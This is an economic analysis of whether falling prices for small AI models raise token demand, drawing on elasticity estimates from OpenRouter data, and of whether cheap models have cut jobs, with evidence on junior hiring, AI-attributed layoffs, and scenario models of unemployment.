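Suppose the contracts firm pays $300 to have a small model summarize 10,000 contracts, and the price per contract then halves. With an elasticity of −0.5, the firm would have about 14,100 contracts summarized and its bill would fall to $212. With an elasticity of −1, it would have 20,000 summarized and still pay $300. With an elasticity of −1.5, it would have about 28,300 summarized and pay $424.

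An elasticity beyond −1 means that customers spend more in total after a price cut. Economists often call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption. AI companies and their investors stand to gain or lose a lot depending on which side of −1 the true figure is. Fortune's *Tokens are getting cheaper* (June 2026) discussed why companies were spending more on AI as its unit price fell. In the same magazine, Roytburg's *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (September 2026) treated falling prices as a threat to the industry.

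### What the usage data show

The simplest method is to compare the price and popularity of different models. Aubakirova and colleagues did this with OpenRouter's records, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025, using the prices customers paid after discounts for cached text. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and had about one and a half times the traffic. Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model, cost about a third as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had nearly 6,000 times as much traffic.

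This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of a price cut, because expensive models are usually better. If Anthropic had halved the price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its use might have risen sharply, and we could not have predicted that from the comparison. The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, do not present the figure as a causal estimate.

Demirer and colleagues came closer to holding quality constant by comparing hosts that sold the same open-weight model at different prices. Their data had 32,539 daily observations, each covering one model at one host. The elasticity was −0.55 when they adjusted only for the date and for features such as speed, and −1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model. Their preferred estimate, which also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, was −1.11.

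Even the estimate of −1.11 probably overstates how much a general price cut would increase total use. A host that cuts its price attracts customers who were already using the same model through other hosts. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the response was automatic routing rather than customers' decisions. For these reasons the researchers concluded that the Jevons paradox probably does not hold in the short run.

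The newest estimates are in the paper by Zhang and colleagues dated 2 December 2026. Their main sample has 11,004 weekly observations of 261 paid models on OpenRouter between February 2024 and May 2026. They related each model's share of traffic to its price, ability, speed and other features, and estimated a price elasticity of about −0.7. They suspected this was too close to zero, because expensive models may have advantages that test scores don't measure.

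They therefore tried two other methods. One followed a closed model's share for 16 weeks after its developer changed the list price, and gave an elasticity of about −0.87 (95% interval −0.36 to −1.49). The other inferred the elasticity from profit margins. A seller facing price-sensitive customers has to keep its margin low, so the observed gross margin of 73% implies an elasticity of roughly −1.4 to −1.9, provided that developers set prices to maximize profit. That assumption is doubtful during a price war, when a company may accept lower profits to win customers. None of the three methods uses an experiment that charges some customers less than others.

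The table shows what each estimate would imply if one seller cut its price to a tenth and all other prices stayed the same. Agent-1-mini is cheaper than Agent-1 by the same factor. Most of the price changes behind the estimates were far smaller than this, so the results are only illustrative.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Use of the model | Customers' spending on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues, across models | −0.06 | 1.15 times | 0.11 times |
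| Zhang and colleagues, across models | −0.7 | 5 times | 0.5 times |
| Zhang and colleagues, after list price changes | −0.87 | 7 times | 0.7 times |
| Demirer and colleagues, across hosts of one model | −1.11 | 13 times | 1.3 times |
| Zhang and colleagues, from profit margins | −1.4 to −1.9 | 25 to 79 times | 2.5 to 8 times |

OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and many chose the marketplace for that reason. Large companies with negotiated contracts are mostly absent from the data and probably respond less to price, at least within a few months.

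### The case that businesses pay for ability

Zhang and colleagues used the same data to estimate how a model's capability affects its share of traffic. Other things being equal, a model one standard deviation more capable than another has about 15 times the share. On their main estimates, the weaker model would have to cut its price to about a fiftieth to make up the difference. A new frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of becoming established, mostly to newer models from other companies. Price cuts on older models account for almost none of the loss.

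Anthropic's data also suggest that businesses care more about a model's ability than its price. In September 2025, Anthropic compared the tasks for which businesses used Claude and found that the more expensive ones tended to be more common. It concluded that cost matters much less than what a model can do, how easily a firm can deploy it and how much the work is worth. But the more expensive tasks also tend to be more valuable. A long programming job uses many tokens and also saves an engineer's time, so its popularity does not prove that firms would ignore a higher price. These firms had also already chosen a relatively expensive supplier.

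People who can choose between Claude models tend to pick a stronger one for harder work. Among paying users of the Claude app, 55% chose Opus for coding and 45% for educational tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Businesses that pay by the token adjusted their choice to the difficulty of the task about twice as strongly as app users did. We would expect this of customers who see the cost of every request, since they can save money on easy work and pay for a stronger model when they need one.

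Open-weight models are the strongest evidence that price alone doesn't determine which models customers use. Demirer and colleagues calculated that these models cost 87% less in 2025 than closed models with the same test scores. Yet open-weight models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic that December. Either the tests don't measure something customers value, or customers avoid these models for other reasons, such as concerns about privacy and customer support.

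Buyers have also responded to falling prices by switching to better models. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025, while the median ability of the models they used, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a later version of the study, which compares this to the history of personal computers and smartphones, where buyers got much better products for slightly less money.

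### The case that cheap models create new uses

The same study contains evidence for the opposite view. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it mostly took traffic from the previous Sonnet. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and inexpensive coding model, both became very popular without an immediate fall in the use of other models, so their traffic seems to have been largely new. Aubakirova and colleagues similarly concluded that as cheap, capable models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 spread into more products, people sent them longer texts and ran them more often, and total use rose sharply.

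These are case studies of successful models, so other causes are possible. A large new customer might have arrived in the same week, or the developer might have temporarily offered the model for free. Many equally cheap models attracted almost no users. A low price seems to create new uses only when the model is also good enough for them.

Short-run estimates would miss much of this effect even if it were large. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of one model on the same day, and Zhang and colleagues compared models in the same week. Both methods exclude market-wide growth by design. If thousands of companies built AI into their products because prices fell over three years, the estimates would not include that growth. A firm may also need a year to design a product, test it and find customers, so its response to a price cut in July would not appear in August.

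The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid fell by 17% a year, or about 39% between February 2024 and October 2026. With an elasticity of −1.11, this would have raised use by about 75%, a tiny part of the long-run increase of 14,000-fold.

A fairer test treats better quality as a price cut. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a model with the same ability, speed and other features fell by 71% a year, or about 27-fold over the whole period. With the same elasticity, use would have grown about 40-fold. Lower prices could explain all of the growth only if the long-run elasticity were about −2.9, much larger in magnitude than any of the short-run estimates.

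Much of the remaining growth probably came from new customers, from agents that use many tokens per job, and from models that could do work earlier ones could not. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) dates the takeoff of coding agents to November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 made them "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis". Claude Code had been on sale since February 2025. Neither new model was small, and lower prices for the older models would not have made those models reliable.

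### Did the price war increase use?

The October 2026 traffic figure comes after the largest price cuts, but their effect on traffic cannot be determined from it. OpenRouter handled a little over 250 billion tokens a day in the spring of 2025, according to *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025). To reach 164 trillion a week by October 2026, its traffic must have doubled about every twelve weeks on average. At that pace, it would have doubled between OpenAI's price cut on 30 July and late October even if no price had changed.

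With an elasticity of −0.7, the 80% price cut would have tripled the use of GPT-5.6 Luna. Much of that increase would have come from users switching from other models, and Luna was one of hundreds on the marketplace, so the effect on total traffic could have been too small to notice. DeepSeek also raised the price of V4-Flash in August, after it had become popular, which would have reduced its use.

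Existing customers should have had enough time to switch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that customers on OpenRouter complete half of their eventual response to a new model or price in five and a half weeks, and about three-quarters in ten weeks. Comparing weekly traffic for Luna and its closest rivals before and after 30 July would therefore be a good test of how much customers switch. It would take longer to see whether the price cuts led to new products.

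Some customers may have begun to economize before the price war. Citadel Securities (2026) pointed in June to a decline in the Silicon Data LLM Expenditure Index, which tracks the price and mix of the tokens people buy. The trading firm thought the decline might partly reflect customers moving to cheaper models as they became more sensitive to the total cost of using AI. The index also falls when companies cut their prices, so the decline does not prove that customers switched. Even if they did, they were already using AI, so their switching would not show that AI had spread to new users.

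### What else holds firms back

A firm needs to give a model the right information before the model can do complex work. Anthropic found that businesses with complex tasks tended to send Claude very long inputs. In many companies, the necessary facts are scattered across departments, or employees know them but have never written them down. Tokens are now a trivial expense, but gathering and organizing the information can require new data systems and changes to how people work.

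A single obstacle can stop an AI project. Anthropic's examples are a task that needs better reasoning than the model can manage, internal data that the firm cannot access, and missing regulatory approval. A lower price removes none of these obstacles. It helps most in firms that have already overcome them and want to use AI more, which fits the slow growth in the number of firms using AI and the rapid growth in tokens used.

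Many Claude users also said that AI lacks judgment and management skills, especially the experienced ones, in a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026 and linked to the usage records of about 9,700 people. Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year. The survey leaves out people who do not use Claude, and about 30% of its respondents work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Firms that have not adopted AI may have quite different reasons for not doing so.

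### OpenBrain's $35 billion

*AI 2027* predicted that OpenBrain would earn $35 billion in 2026 and spend $40 billion on computing. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. It has grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's about 4.5-fold, according to Epoch AI data that Zhang and colleagues cite. If OpenAI's revenue kept growing steadily at that rate, it would total about $36 billion in 2026, close to the scenario's figure. Somewhat slower growth would leave OpenAI several billion dollars short.

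OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their revenue by model, but small models probably bring in a modest share. Free users account for much of their use, and subscribers pay the same monthly fee whichever model they use. Businesses that pay by the token spend much less in total than OpenBrain's revenue would suggest. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated the whole market for pay-by-token access at $8.4 billion in mid-2025, up from $3.5 billion at the start of that year.

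The low prices also limit revenue from small models. OpenRouter is a marketplace that serves customers of nearly every major developer. If every token it handled in October 2026 had gone to GPT-6 Luna, with ten input tokens for each output token, the total bill at list price would have been about $22 million a week, or $1.2 billion a year. That is about 3% of OpenBrain's revenue.

In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-priced model, handled about 47% of the tokens on OpenRouter's marketplace but earned 83% of the revenue from paid models. A small model can be very popular and still earn its developer little, so OpenAI's revenue could match OpenBrain's without much of it coming from a real counterpart to Agent-1-mini.

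## Have cheap models taken jobs?

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, including software development, but it has had no detectable effect on total employment in the United States. No study isolates the effect of small models. The best payroll data end in June 2026, a month before the price war began, so they cannot show any effect of GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5.

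*AI 2027*'s best-supported prediction about jobs is turmoil in the market for junior software engineers. There is less evidence that AI has created new jobs or that people who can manage teams of AIs earn very well.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The Stanford study was first issued in August 2025 and updated a year later. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

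Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (1 − 0.89/1.10). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

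Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in others. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, and was flat or rising where people mostly work alongside it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups, so an 11% decline among those young workers amounts to at most about 0.6% of all jobs.

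### Other causes of weak junior hiring

Several other things changed at about the same time. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, which made expansion more expensive. Many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. From 2022, a US tax rule made companies spread deductions for software development over five years instead of taking them at once. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. Companies may also have moved junior work to countries with lower wages.

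To separate some of these causes from AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, then adjusted for other differences between them. The table shows how much worse employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, at firms that have been in the data since 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
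|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Whether the job can be done remotely | 17.3 points |
| How much people work from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, education and working from home together | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Pandemic over-hiring in technology cannot explain all of it, because the gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. Excluding those occupations also removes many of the workers the tax rule affected. If that rule had been the main cause, the gap should have started to close after July 2025, but it grew.

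Offshoring is harder to rule out. Remote jobs are the easiest to move abroad, and adjusting for whether a job can be done remotely barely changes the result. But that is only a rough guide to whether a company moved the job abroad.

The most serious objection concerns education. Adjusting for it cuts the gap in half, and with all three adjustments the 95% interval runs from a 19-point decline to a 3-point increase. The market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may affect graduates most because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which supports the second explanation.

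More and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The researchers reply that the more exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022, so the later decline was not just a return to normal. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations, but government records show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry.

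Earlier versions of the study emphasized comparing workers at the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, the researchers acknowledge that these estimates now depend more on how they set up the analysis. They do not present the 19% as the effect of AI. AI probably caused part of it, since interest rates and remote work would not explain why the decline is limited to young workers in jobs that AI tends to automate.

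### Studies that find little effect

Gimbel and colleagues, at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, used the government's monthly household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. They compared the years after ChatGPT's release with the periods when computers and the internet spread through offices. By late 2025 the mix was changing only slightly faster than in those periods, and the change had begun before ChatGPT.

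Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots had about the same pay and hours as similar workers who did not, and the researchers ruled out average effects of more than a few percent.

The main objection to both studies is that they could easily miss a decline in junior hiring. The mix of occupations can stay the same while each occupation hires fewer beginners, and a survey of people with jobs leaves out those who weren't hired. The Danish data also come from 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were reliable. However, the Stanford researchers also found no broad displacement, so the studies' findings conflict less than their headlines suggest.

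### Employment in the autumn of 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.2% in September and 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4% over the year. That rate should have risen if AI were already replacing large numbers of office workers.

The graduate figure covers only people aged 25 and over, so it leaves out most recent graduates. The total rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labor force shrank by a million in a year. If those million people were all still looking for work, the rate would be about 4.6%, slightly higher than the year before. But many people leave the labor force to retire or study, and lower immigration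 also reduces it.

Hiring is weak. Employment fell by 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Whatever the cause, a weak market with few layoffs is especially hard on people looking for a first job.

### Junior software engineers and the people who manage AIs

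Research by the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code found that job postings for beginner software developers fell by 27% in four years, while pay for senior developers jumped (described in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job*). In October, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that US software listings had risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, but that employment of young developers had fallen by 20%.

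The four-year comparison exaggerates the decline because it starts in 2022, near the peak of the hiring boom. Job postings are also an unreliable measure of hiring, because AI makes it easier to write advertisements for jobs that a company may not fill. The payroll records avoid this problem and also show a decline. However, they may not be independent of the 20% figure, since the first version of the Stanford study had already reported a drop of nearly 20% among developers aged 22 to 25.

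"Turmoil" is a fair description of a market in which total listings recover while beginners find fewer openings. AI 2027's explanation also fits fairly well. A computer science degree mostly teaches knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on such knowledge, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on practice and mentoring.

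The evidence on people who manage AIs is less direct because official statistics don't list this as an occupation. Product managers, who decide what engineers should build, may come closest. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which uses data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies, concludes that product managers seem to be doing well while demand for engineers has stalled. This could mean that deciding what to build is worth more when AI writes the code, but it does not show that these managers supervise AIs.

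The rise in senior developers' pay is consistent with AI 2027's claim. However, the Stanford study found that firms had adjusted employment more than base pay. The study's pay data did not include bonuses or shares, which make up much of well-paid engineers' income, so it could have missed very high earnings among a small group.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, or 28% of the month's total, and 142,393 in the first 11 months of 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The 11-month figure was 160% higher than a year earlier, but it is still fewer than one in a thousand American jobs.

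*Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that employers announced 41% fewer job cuts so far in 2026 than in the same months of 2025. More than half of that decline came from the government, which had made exceptionally large cuts in 2025. But technology companies announced 178,450 cuts, 16% more than a year earlier.

An employer's stated reason for layoffs is weak evidence of what caused them. Investors may react better to a company that says it is adopting AI than to one that says its sales are poor. Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast have argued that a credible plan must name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Some companies may instead avoid mentioning AI to protect their reputation. Layoff counts also leave out jobs that companies never advertise, so they miss most of AI's effect if it mainly reduces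 hiring, as the payroll data suggest.

The price cuts on small models probably did not cause the November increase, although the largest of them came two months before it. Employers attributed only about 1,300 job cuts to AI in October. Much of the November total came from long-term plans outside the technology industry. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Cheaper tokens probably have little to do with automation in factories and warehouses.

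AI has also created jobs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs compared 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 construction jobs building data centers. The difference between these figures is not AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff count omits jobs that companies never filled, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. Laid-off programmers are also unlikely to become electricians. Still, the figures support AI 2027's claim that AI has both taken and created jobs.

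### Price or reliability?

Cheap models could take jobs by making it cheaper to automate routine work than to pay a person to do it. But only the best models may be reliable enough to replace anyone, in which case small models would have little effect on jobs, however cheap they are.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes two views of how quickly AI will affect jobs. People who expect rapid job losses point out that AI can do many tasks for less money than a worker, at any hour and without health insurance or payroll taxes. Those who expect slow change argue that mistakes, unusual cases and the difficulty of reorganizing a company will slow adoption.

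The timing of the decline in junior hiring gives limited support to either mechanism. The 15% shortfall of July 2025 came before GPT-5 mini and the other small models that nearly matched flagships later that year. The gap grew by about half a percentage point a month until then and slightly more slowly over the next 11 months, even though models became much cheaper and much better. This does not rule out an effect of price, because hiring may respond slowly and companies already had weaker cheap models in 2023 and 2024.

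### Customer support

Small models should be well suited to customer support, because many requests are routine. Suppose a support agent costs $20 an hour and spends ten minutes on each chat. Suppose also that a model handling the same chat reads 30,000 tokens, including earlier messages it rereads for each reply, and writes 2,000.

| Who handles the chat | Cost |
|---|---|
| Human agent | $3.33 |
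| GPT-4 at its 2023 launch price | $1.02 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.004 |

In this example even GPT-4 cost less than a third as much as a person, so token prices were not what kept companies from replacing their staff. The price war saved less than four cents per chat. Astra costs about 32 cents more per chat than Luna, but each extra chat it resolves without a person saves $3.33. Astra is therefore cheaper overall if it resolves at least ten more chats in every hundred than Luna.

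A model's price matters more where wages are low. A human support agent who costs $3 an hour handles the chat for 50 cents. At that wage, a company would save little with Astra after paying people to handle its failures, but could still save a lot with Luna. Cheap models may therefore threaten outsourced support jobs in poorer countries more than similar jobs in the United States, and American payroll data would not show those losses.

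Companies that replaced support staff have had mixed results. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again but kept the assistant.

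Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 support jobs after introducing an automated voice system. It reversed the decision the next month and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant. The workers' union said calls had been increasing. Salesforce made a larger cut and has not announced a similar reversal. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, with some of the displaced workers moving to other jobs in the company.

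Klarna changed course because of poor service, and Commonwealth Bank because it had misjudged the workload. Cheaper tokens would have solved neither problem. Salesforce's cuts show that some companies can automate a large share of routine support, but Benioff credited AI agents in general, so we can't tell from this case whether a small model would have been enough.

### Coding

Reliability matters even more in software, because engineers are expensive and mistakes can be costly to fix. On Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task and GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.18. The difference pays for about three minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, so Astra is cheaper overall if Luna's work takes more than about three extra minutes to check or repair.

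Engineers' choices fit this calculation. More than half of Claude Code sessions ran on Anthropic's large Opus models, and use of coding agents grew rapidly in late 2025 when new flagship models came out, rather than after a price cut. When a flagship delegates work to a small model, the whole agent becomes cheaper, and there is no sensible way to attribute a lost job to only one of the two models.

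The evidence that AI has cut jobs at specific software companies comes mostly from the companies' own announcements. Block, Snap and Atlassian all cited AI as a reason for large layoffs in 2026, according to 中财网. AI's role in these layoffs cannot be separated from the companies' other reasons for reducing costs, and a company can cite AI without having automated the jobs it cut.

There is some evidence that low model prices lead companies to replace customer support workers, mainly where wages are low, but very little that they have this effect in coding. A low price probably affects which model a company uses more than whether it replaces a worker.

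### How one model turns AI progress into unemployment

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much unemployment AI might cause by 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, although it states that the views are the researchers' own. In its economic model, each task goes to labor or capital, whichever costs less per unit of output. Labor's cost is the wage divided by the worker's output, and capital's is its rent divided by its output. AI takes over a task when it becomes productive enough to be cheaper than a worker.

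The calculation first multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect by how widely firms use it for them. AI takes over some of this work and helps people with the rest, and some new tasks for people appear. If automation still reduces the demand for office and professional workers ("cognitive workers" in the paper), their wages would have to fall to keep everyone employed.

Wages adjust slowly in the model, closing about half of the gap in a year. Firms therefore stop replacing people who quit and then lay off others. Displaced workers have to find jobs, mostly in occupations they do not know. Searching outside their own group is 17% as effective as searching within it in the modest scenario, and 4% as effective in the extreme scenario.

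| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | More than double |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
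| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, total unemployment in the model would be 3.8%. In the modest scenario, AI adds 0.1 percentage points, which is no more than the change in the official rate between October and November 2026. In the extreme scenario, which the paper compares with forecasts such as AI 2027, AI automates 27% of all tasks, or more than 40% of cognitive work. Unemployment then rises above the peak it reached after the 2008 financial crisis.

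All three scenarios start in mid-2026, when AI was involved in about 1.4% of tasks, and they differ little until after 2027. Low unemployment now is therefore consistent with all three. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios, and many of the 2030 values are assumptions. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply an outcome close to the substantial scenario.

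Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effects, and some of the paper's inputs come from the company's own data on Claude. The direction of any bias is unclear, since a company might want its product to look both powerful and manageable. The paper lists its parameters and sources, and an online version lets readers change the assumptions. The omissions in the paper's economic model are a more important problem. Everyone in a group of occupations earns the same wage, so the model cannot show whether beginners suffer more than experienced workers. It also leaves out the further job losses that can follow when unemployed people spend less.

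The model has no separate prices for small and flagship AI models, but a price cut could affect its results indirectly by encouraging more firms to use AI. In the modest scenario, doubling that use would raise the share of tasks done with AI from 4% to 8%. Cheap models might also replace more workers, because about three-quarters of business use billed by the token looks like automation, compared with about half of use in the Claude app. But these businesses may have tasks that are easier to automate.

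### How to isolate the effect of small models

The exposure ratings in the Stanford study cover language models in general. To isolate the effect of small models, researchers would have to sort tasks by whether a small model does them well enough, only a flagship does, or neither does. They could then compare junior hiring in occupations made up mostly of each type of task, before and after the price cuts of July to October 2026.

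If firms replace workers mainly because AI is cheap, hiring should fall most in occupations where small models are good enough. If ability matters more, hiring should fall most after new flagship models are released, in occupations where only those models are reliable. OpenAI's price cut of 30 July is especially useful for testing this because it made Luna much cheaper and left Sol's price unchanged. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, but researchers would also need records of which models each firm uses.

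Comparing hiring at firms that use small models with hiring at firms that do not would be misleading, because a struggling company might both adopt a cheap model and stop hiring to save money. A better method would be for an AI company to give randomly chosen business customers a long-term discount on its small model and then track their hiring for a year or two. This would still miss jobs lost at competitors and jobs created at new companies.
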